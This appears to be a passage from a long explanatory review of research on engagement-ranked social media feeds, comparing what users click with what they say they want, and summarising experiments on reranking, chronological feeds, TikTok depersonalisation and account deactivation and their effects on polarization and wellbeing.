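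Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that maximizes the user's expected enrichment, given that she will choose between it and her outside option. They assume that the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at that moment. In practice, a platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, assuming that temptation affects ratings less than it affects choices. It would also have to ask users about their lives off the platform.

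The researchers tested the strategy with MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The data don't record which films people were offered or turned down, so they reconstructed choices from the times of the ratings. They assumed that a rating measures enrichment alone, estimated how tempting each film was, and then simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method produced more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

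The test is weak evidence about real viewers because the simulated viewers behaved according to the model on which the method is based. It shows that the method works if the model is right. The model also fits some products better than others. Anwar and colleagues note that on X or Instagram, a user has usually consumed a post by the time she sees it, so there is hardly any choice to influence.

### Quick choices make biased rankings

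Both models assume that people sometimes act without thinking and that this distorts what a system learns about them. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this using favouritism towards one's own group, a bias that many people would disown. Earlier psychological research had found more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones, so an algorithm trained on quick behaviour should be more biased than one trained on careful choices.

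In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, and the researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that signaled race and gender. They also varied time pressure: some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone from their own group, and hurried ones were 3.1 points more likely. Participants chose about 18 percent of the films recommended by people outside their group, so neither effect is trivial.

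The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices, which placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and another on the unhurried choices, which placed them about one place higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear favouritism in people's choices in either condition, so the effect of hurry on those choices didn't replicate. The algorithms trained on them still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places with the hurried data and 1.9 with the unhurried data. Averaging over many similar cases removes much of the noise in individual choices, so an algorithm can turn a small bias in the data into a visible difference in rank.

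Agan and colleagues next compared two of Facebook's algorithms. One ranked posts in the News Feed, where people react quickly. The other ranked suggested friends in "People You May Know", where users put more thought into their decisions, according to a separate survey of 300 people. In the main study, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Users didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 who were asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

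Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from people of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. The users' ratings showed no such preference. The researchers also checked suggested friends for 436 of the users. They detected no difference and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. In India, they compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users and found a gap of 1.11 places in the News Feed. They found no clear gap in suggested friends, though that estimate was imprecise.

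Own-group posts in users' least-wanted quarter ranked higher than other people's posts in the next quarter up, even though the gap was only about one place in 60. The ranking therefore followed users' stated wishes only loosely. Audits of other feeds have measured this mismatch more directly. The bias toward own-group posts also seemed to grow as people used the feed. In a smaller group of 104 users, own-group posts made up 44.7 percent of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9 percent of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on.

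The Facebook study can't prove that quick behaviour caused the bias, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways and their code is secret. Users also rated how familiar suggested friends were, which isn't quite the same as how much they wanted to add them. The first film experiment is better evidence of the cause, since the researchers controlled the time pressure.

Some kinds of engagement may be much better evidence of preference than others, because they take more thought. Watching a clip to the end takes less thought than writing a comment, yet TikTok's formula added predictions of both, according to a 2021 report in *The New York Times*. Agan and colleagues propose measuring how automatic each behaviour is and correcting the ranking for it. The same reasoning supports Narayanan's worry about ranking by how long people pause on a post.

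### Would dissatisfied users leave?

The most common reply to this argument is that people will stop using a platform that makes them miserable. On this view, a company that optimises retention rather than this week's viewing time would have to give people what they want.

The two-selves model partly supports this reply. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so return visits carry information that minutes do not. In the example, each feed's clips are worth 20 in total to the user, and she opens the app only if spending the same time elsewhere wouldn't be worth more. Feed A takes 11 minutes, so it keeps everyone whose next-best activity is worth less than 20/11, or about 1.82 a minute. Feed B takes 19 minutes, so it keeps only those below 20/19, or about 1.05. If many users have alternatives worth between 1.05 and 1.82 a minute, B loses them, and a company that optimised retention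 would choose A. If almost nobody does, the two feeds retain nearly the same people, and retention gives the company little reason to prefer A.

There is also evidence from inside the companies in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop that included staff from seven major platforms. In one experiment it describes, Facebook removed some quality measures, mainly penalties for clickbait and pages full of adverts, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it had classified as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

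In both cases the better feed won in a long test but would have lost in a short one. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures raise long-term retention. They also agreed that ranking by predicted engagement retains more people than chronological order, so anyone who trusts retention as a guide has to count this in favour of engagement ranking.

However, retention is hard to optimise. Cunningham and colleagues note that finding the weights that maximise it would take many large, long experiments. Companies therefore instead optimise for behaviour they can measure quickly. Some researchers have built recommenders that learn from return visits instead of clicks, but this helps users only if coming back is a sign of satisfaction.

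Even if a company could measure perfectly what its users want, it would please them only as far as doing so was profitable. Suppose a better feed costs 5 percent of the advertising revenue from each visit. If people then visit 10 percent more often, revenue rises by 4.5 percent (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). If they visit only 3 percent more often, revenue falls by about 2 percent, and the company keeps the worse feed. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) analyse this trade-off in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, using a model where satisfaction builds up over past visits and affects whether people return.

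The model by Calvano and colleagues includes "friction", which makes people who have stopped using an app less likely to use it again. With friction of 0.5, a user who is satisfied enough to have an 80 percent chance of continuing while active has a 40 percent chance of returning in each period after she stops. Calvano and colleagues show that more friction can lead a company to satisfy its users more, because it loses more when one leaves. Push notifications reduce friction. If they cut it to 0.1, the same user has a 72 percent chance of returning, so the company has less reason to satisfy her. A company also has less reason to satisfy its users if they have to use its network for work.

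Habit is a bigger problem for the reply, because it removes the decision the reply depends on. Someone who opens an app whenever she is waiting for a lift doesn't first consider whether the visit will be worth it. In the example, if p rises to 0.95, a visit lasts 29 minutes and leaves her worse off by 9. The deliberate self would stay away, but a user with a strong habit may open the app every day, and the company would record perfect retention. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits habit and that habit may explain much of people's overuse.

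Friends can keep people on an app even if every visit is a considered choice. Suppose everyone a teenager knows makes plans on one app. An evening away from it then means missing out, so the value of her next-best activity falls from 1 to 0.5 a minute. A visit to feed B is now worth 20 − 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 to her, up from 1, although the feed hasn't changed. She is right to stay while her friends are there, and they may each be right to stay for the same reason. Yet they might all prefer that nobody used the app, which none of them can achieve by leaving alone.

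## Do feeds show people what they say they want?

If engagement were a good guide to what people want, users would say they wanted most of the posts in an engagement-ranked feed. They would also say this about a larger share of those posts than of posts picked in a simpler way. Researchers have tested this on Twitter, now X, by collecting users' real feeds and asking them about the posts.

### Rating posts one by one

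Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts of each user's engagement-ranked feed, behind an overlay that stopped the user from reading them in advance. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user how each post's author seemed to feel, how the post made the user feel, whether it was political, and whether the user wanted to see posts like it on Twitter ("Yes", "Indifferent" or "No"). Many people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

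Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one helps separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows many angry people will see a lot of anger in either feed, so only the difference between the feeds is evidence about the ranking.

That difference was clearest for anger. Posts in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger, where one SD is the usual spread between users' chronological feeds. Twenty-six percent of posts in the engagement feed expressed at least slight anger, compared with 18 percent in the chronological feed. Posts in the engagement feed also expressed 0.24 SD more hostility from one political side toward the other. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side.

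Readers reported more happiness with the engagement feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less anger, since companies test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to what cheers them up. Readers can misjudge an author's mood, so the researchers also had the AI model GPT-4 label the posts. Its labels gave much the same results, with a larger difference in anger among political posts.

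The users' answers about what they wanted were less dramatic. Overall they rated the engagement feed slightly higher, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political posts lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. The longer version of the study that Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) posted first gives the answers as percentages:

| | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
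| All posts: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political posts: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The two feeds contained about the same amount of politics. The engagement feed did worse on political posts but slightly better overall, so it must have done better on non-political posts, such as jokes and posts about sport or hobbies.

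The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, although the main political effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The engagement feed also may not have ranked posts purely by engagement. Elon Musk's posts filled about 8 percent of its places, appearing 1,387 times, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. During the fieldwork, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied.

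### What a small lead over chronological order means

Users wanted nearly two-thirds of the posts in the engagement-ranked feed and rejected about one in eight, so these results don't support the claim that engagement ranking mostly shows people things they dislike. Someone who switched to chronological order would, on average, see slightly fewer posts she wanted, though she would probably like the political posts better.

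A chronological feed doesn't predict what anyone wants. The engagement feed predicted ten kinds of behaviour for each post, yet it showed people only about two more posts they wanted in every hundred. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. If they stayed because they were seeing more of what they wanted, the difference in the ratings would probably be bigger. The pattern looks more like the case in the two-selves model where posts become harder to stop reading without becoming much more valuable.

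However, the ratings may understate the engagement feed's advantage. "Yes" covers both a mildly interesting post and the best one of the week, so a feed with more of the best posts would get little credit for them. Users also judged posts one at a time and did not say which feed they preferred. A chronological feed with five versions of the same news story might get five "Yes" answers and still be tedious.

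### A feed built from the ratings

To see what a feed based on stated preferences might look like, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty posts each user had rated and kept the ten rated highest, breaking ties at random. They scored "Yes" as 1, "Indifferent" as 0 and "No" as −1. The average rating rose from 0.53 in the engagement feed to 0.89. Some rise was guaranteed, because the researchers picked the posts using the same answers they then averaged. A platform can't ask users about every post, so it would have to predict their answers, as several already do to a limited extent.

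The changes in content are more informative. The table shows how content differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations. The last column shows a variant that subtracted half a point from the scores of posts expressing hostility toward the other political side.

| | Engagement feed | Ranked by ratings | Ratings with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
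| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking by ratings removed most of the extra anger and hostility, almost entirely by dropping posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 33 percent of political posts in the ratings feed, compared with 34 percent in the engagement feed. There was no statistically significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

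The engagement feed also showed left-leaning users more posts from the other side. Right-leaning posts made up 16 percent of the political posts in their engagement feed and 8 percent in their chronological one. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning posts was 21 percent in both. A feed based on what users say they want could therefore be both calmer and more one-sided than the engagement feed.

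On Twitter, ranking posts by users' ratings increased the share from the user's own political side. By contrast, Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's ranking favoured posts by people of the user's own race, but users' ratings did not. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate preference, not only by reflex.

The hostility penalty cut attacks on the reader's opponents from 33 to 17 percent of political posts without giving users fewer posts they wanted. A hostile post with a "Yes" still scored 0.5, above any post the user felt indifferent about, so the penalty only changed the order of posts with the same rating. Users said "Yes" to nearly two-thirds of the posts, or about eleven out of eighteen once duplicates are removed, but the feed had only ten places, so the penalty helped decide which of those posts appeared. As with Mary's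 health plan, the user's own judgement left several acceptable options, and the choice architect needed another reason to choose among them.

The simulation's main weakness is its small pool of posts. A platform can choose from thousands, whereas each of these feeds drew on about twenty, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The researchers also didn't include the simulation in the plan they registered in advance, so it is better treated as a promising first look than as a test.

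### Comparing the feed with people's values

People can also describe what matters to them in general, without judging particular posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared such descriptions with the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, security and concern for nature.

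Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in each post. Using only posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach "For You". For example, the algorithm amplifies tradition if posts that express it get through more often than others.

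Posts about following rules, security and tradition reached people's feeds more often, while posts about caring, dependability and the natural world reached them less often. Schwartz's theory groups the first three values under "conservation", which here doesn't mean protecting nature.

The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking in the feed data, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's values tended to match those expressed by the accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15, which means the algorithm had a slight tendency to amplify values that people ranked lower.

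A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes the tilt rather than the whole feed. The posts came from accounts that broadly matched the user's values, so the "For You" feed could still match those values reasonably well overall. The value a post expresses also isn't the same as the user's reason for wanting to see it. For example, someone who cares strongly about kindness may want to read about cruelty in prisons.

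The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, planned in advance as a check, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for misalignment is much stronger for Democrats, and it's unclear whether Republicans experience any. Members of both parties overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the pattern. Participants tended to like and repost things that matched their values. Among Democrats, the correlation with their own values was 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts, and among Republicans it was 0.22 and 0.28. Replies showed almost no such correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People sometimes reply in order to argue, and Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she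 dislikes could therefore lead the system to show her more of them.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The engagement data came from 149 participants and covered 961 actions, of which only about 65 (6.8 percent) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say a larger experiment is still needed to test whether replies cause the effect. By August 2026, X had cut the value of a reply from 27 likes to ten. If replies were a large part of the cause, the mismatch should now be smaller, and repeating the audit would help test this.

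Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary of the study, overstates the findings. It reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. In the study, that could at most be true of Democrats' replies, and likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern. The article is more cautious about remedies. The team has built a tool that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that such feeds differ substantially from engagement-driven ones, but Epstein warns in the article that they might do little more than echo personal tastes.

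### Young adults arrange a feed

Researchers can also find out what people want by letting them order the posts themselves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, did this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, ten men and ten women. Each participant chose one of three fictional young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a conservative) and designed a news feed for that person rather than for themselves.

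After taking a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to those from unreliable ones, but they had not clearly engaged more with reliable sources while scrolling. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy post once and then getting a flood of similar ones.

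In the interview, each participant described what the fictional person's feed should be like, then ordered 15 real Facebook posts and removed any that didn't belong. Kim and colleagues compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement.

They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which averages the share of posts that two rankings have in common in first place, in the first two places, in the first three, and so on, with the most weight on the top places. If one feed begins A, B, C and the other begins B, A, C, they have nothing in common in first place, but their first two places contain the same posts, as do their first three. Identical rankings score 1, and rankings with no posts in common score 0.

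The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed about two-thirds of a standard deviation less than randomly generated feeds did. Random feeds are generated without regard to engagement, so the lower overlap means that participants tended to move the most engaging posts down or remove them. When they explained their choices, 11 of the 20 participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, and 5 mentioned entertainment.

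The design made this result likely, though. The researchers deliberately mixed reliable news and science with conspiracy theories and hyper-partisan pages, and the engagement ranking put less trustworthy sources near the top. They also asked participants to name their values just before sorting the posts. They excluded four people from the interviews because the survey showed no gap between what those people wanted and what they did. The study helps explain how people with this gap reason about a feed, but it can't show how common the gap is. The comparison feed was also not personalised, so it was much cruder than Twitter's.

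Even in this group, four participants built something close to an engagement feed. Two did it on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two said they wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. They ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts, so their feeds didn't match what they said they wanted even though they had arranged them themselves.

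### Do survey answers flatter the speaker?

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, partly because people may give answers that make them look good. A man might tell a researcher he wants sober reporting and then open celebrity gossip. If he gave that answer only to look good, what he opens in his feed is better evidence of what he wants.

This objection explains some of the Twitter results better than others. Users rated posts from both feeds in one shuffled list, so a general wish to seem agreeable would have raised the ratings of both. But the engagement feed had more angry political posts, and people may be embarrassed to admit enjoying those, which could explain some of its lower political ratings. Embarrassment doesn't explain the simulated feed, because people trying to look fair-minded would have said they didn't want attacks on their opponents. These users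 asked for so many that the simulated feed had about as large a share of them as Twitter's.

The objection applies more strongly to the study of young adults because participants explained their choices to an interviewer. Kim and colleagues used fictional people to reduce the pressure of revealing one's own tastes, but this also changed the question from what participants want to what they think others should see. The feeds in that study mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as evenly as the engagement feed did. One participant wanted the fictional reader "not to be stuck in a preconception that they're the good guys". Twitter users choosing for themselves, by contrast, leaned toward their own side. People may want more balance for others than for themselves, although the studies also differed in their participants and posts.

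People may have flattered themselves in the questionnaire about values too, since it is easy to claim to care about others. Their answers did match the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted, so the answers weren't only flattery. But behaviour isn't free of flattery either, because reposts are public and people choose what to be seen endorsing. Reposts matched stated values better than likes did, as one would expect if both reposts and stated values partly reflect the image people want to present.

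A stronger test is to give people what they say they want and see how they respond. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to click on the ideal ones and enjoyed them less, but they felt that their time was better spent and that they were better off. They were also more willing to pay for the service and to use it again. The click results support the economists' complaint that stated preferences predict behaviour poorly. But if people had named those ideals only to look good, they would have had little reason to value the service more after getting what they asked for.

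Even people who aren't trying to flatter themselves can describe what they want badly. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an AI interviewer helped users specify a feed by suggesting refinements and asking about cases they hadn't considered. The resulting feed was preferred to a baseline feed in 48 percent of comparisons, and the baseline was preferred in 29 percent. The other 23 percent were neutral. A cut-down version of the process did no better than the baseline. The full interview helped most when users had at first left out their more specific or unusual preferences. Rating posts one at a time, as the Twitter users did, avoids some of this difficulty because it is easier for people to recognise a post they want than to describe it in advance.

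## Wellbeing when the ranking is changed or the app is given up

Someone can want to see most of the posts in their feed and still feel worse for having spent an hour on it. Wellbeing researchers therefore ask participants about their lives rather than the posts, for example whether they have felt cheerful, anxious or well rested lately.

Researchers ask whether people would feel better if an app ranked its posts differently, and whether they would feel better without the app. These questions are easy to confuse. A woman who watches clips until 1 a.m. might be fine with better clips, or she might need to be off her phone at midnight, whatever is on it. Researchers study the first question by changing the feeds of a random group of users, and the second by paying a random group to deactivate their accounts.

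### Three months of chronological order

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Nearly 7,200 American adults on Facebook and 8,800 on Instagram got the chronological feed, according to Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*.

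People who were switched to a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the apps than people who kept the ranked feed. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that the ranked-feed group spent 73 percent more time per day than the average American user, and the chronological-feed group spent 37 percent more (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Both groups were heavy users, and lighter users might react differently.

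Fortune (2023) reports that people without the algorithm spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. Swapping one ranked feed for another may not change how someone feels.

The chronological feed was more civil but less reliable. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts fell by 43 percent, from about 3.2 percent of the feed. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, from 2.6 percent of the feed to about 4.4 percent, and political posts rose by 15 percent. People also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

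None of this detectably changed political knowledge, opinions on issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between a person's feelings toward their own political side and toward the other. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the two kinds of feed and also found no change in affective polarization.

The main outcomes of the 2020 experiment were political, so it is much better evidence about time spent than about mood. The drop in time spent is also ambiguous, because in the two-selves model people leave sooner if posts are less worth reading as well as if they are easier to stop reading, and only the second is good for them.

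### Moving hostile posts down the page

Switching to chronological order changes a whole feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, targeted only posts expressing partisan animosity in the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They worked without X's help, using a browser extension that sent each person's "For You" feed to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order.

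Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain the method in detail in an earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model picked out political posts and checked each for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the change.

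The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three. They then ran two trials at the same time. In one, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half, who saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts from each participant's own political side to the feeds of a random half, who saw 23 percent more.

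Participants answered short questions inside the feed and a longer survey afterwards. The table shows the differences from the control groups, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |

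Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. In the survey afterwards, people reported how often they had felt each of 15 emotions while reading social media that week. Their answers showed no clear difference in anger or sadness either.

The placement of the questions helps explain this. In the first trial, a question appeared in the feed just after the spot where X had put a hostile post. The control group had probably just read that post, while the treated group reached the question without seeing it. The five points of anger therefore measure how people feel moments after a hostile post, not later that evening. Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effect was probably short-lived. The later survey was also cruder, with five steps from "never" to "all the time", so it could have missed a small lasting effect.

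Participants' expectations probably didn't produce the results, because 74 percent said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. But the researchers recruited only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and did so in the summer of an election year. People who see little political content would have less to gain.

Time on X, visits, likes and reposts didn't change significantly in either trial. At least over a week, X could apparently have spared these users some anger without losing much engagement.

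### Five rankers for six months

A week is too short to tell whether a change in ranking affects people's lives. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment with 9,386 Americans, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension changed the feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit together. They assigned each participant at random to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives had won a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two:

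- *Uprank Bridging* moves up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* does the same and also moves down insults, threats, moral outrage and fearmongering.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces political posts with ones that break stereotypes about the parties, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
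- *Add News* inserts stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The first two rankers use scores from Google's Perspective software, which estimates how strongly a text shows each quality. *Uprank Bridging* sorts posts by their average score for six good qualities. The second ranker subtracts from this average half the average score for divisive persuasion, such as stereotyping, and half the average score for toxicity, such as insults. Suppose a moving personal story that ends in a tirade scores 0.5 for good qualities, 0.6 for divisive persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, and a dull, polite post scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranker puts the story on top, 0.5 to 0.3. The second ranks the polite post higher, because it gets 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.2 and the story gets 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.

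Pooling all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt toward the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of around 40, though that result alone fell just short of statistical significance. Stray and colleagues estimate that the reduction equals about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization.

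Wellbeing didn't change, with a pooled effect of −0.003 SD. The researchers measured it with the World Health Organization's standard five-item questionnaire, which asks how often in the past two weeks the person has felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found daily life interesting.

The results for each ranker are below. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than one time in twenty if the ranker had no effect. "Experience" is an index of what people reported about their time on the platforms, and lower scores are worse.

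| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | +0.003 | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.013 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
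| Add News | −0.044* | −0.016 | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

The headline changes in time spent are −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These figures are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they nearly match the supplement's figures for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of the five rankers gives about −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The directions are the same, but the increase on X looks much smaller, mainly because *Diverse Approval* cut time there by about a sixth. The finding that some rankers increased use of X still stands, and it counts against the idea that changing a platform's own ranking always reduces engagement.

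### A goal the users didn't choose

The paper's abstract says that reports of negative experiences increased, while the main text says that reports of positive experiences fell slightly. The supplement gives only a single index, which fell by 0.038 SD. It combines four questions about whether, in the last two weeks, the person had made a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. The index would fall if good experiences became rarer or bad ones more common, and the supplement has no separate result for either, so it doesn't specifically support either claim.

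The team's preregistered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), wouldn't have settled this. It lists two separate outcomes, but each also combines a question about good experiences with one about bad ones.

People's experience got slightly worse with the rankers. *Add News* had the largest estimated reduction in polarization and the largest estimated decline in experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two possible explanations for the worse experience. The team hadn't tested the rankers on users beforehand, and news about the other side may be "kind of a downer". The paper adds that some rankers replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers, so people may have lost things they valued.

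Here the researchers were the choice architects, and they picked the goal. Participants agreed to "small changes" to their feeds and read in the recruitment survey that the team was trying to make a better user experience. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to feel warmer toward the other party. Less hatred between parties may well be worth a slightly less pleasant feed, since it benefits other people too, but a benefit to society doesn't meet Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves.

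*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* comes closest to avoiding the conflict. It reduced polarization about as much as *Add News* did without clearly worsening people's experience, and people spent more time on X. But the experiment was too small to distinguish the rankers reliably.

### Turning personalisation off on TikTok

Short-video apps rely more on predictions than on whom the user follows, so removing personalisation is a bigger change there. Three studies have tested this, and in each, people used the app less or had less trouble controlling their use.

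*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health.

In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. Everyone had the two feeds in the same order, so some of the change might have happened anyway, for instance because a week of daily surveys made people pay attention to their habits.

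*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a four-week trial on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Participants paid to switch off personalisation used the app less afterwards as well, and said they worked or studied more efficiently.

Less enjoyment and more control is roughly what the two-selves model predicts if personalisation makes clips both better and harder to stop watching. The effect on wellbeing is hard to guess because the two changes could cancel out.

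### Giving up Facebook or Instagram

In the best-known experiment on leaving an app altogether, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day on average, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 SD. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. They also used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

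A much larger trial followed two years later, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that produced the chronological feed experiment. According to Northeastern Global News, it included nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users. The treatment group deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before election day, while the control group did so for only the first of those weeks. Both groups therefore went through deactivation, and the trial compared five more weeks off the app with five weeks back on it.

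Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile.

The Instagram result is uncertain because, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) points out, it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of tests they ran. Each extra test adds another chance of a fluke, so one result among many needs stronger evidence than the result of a single test.

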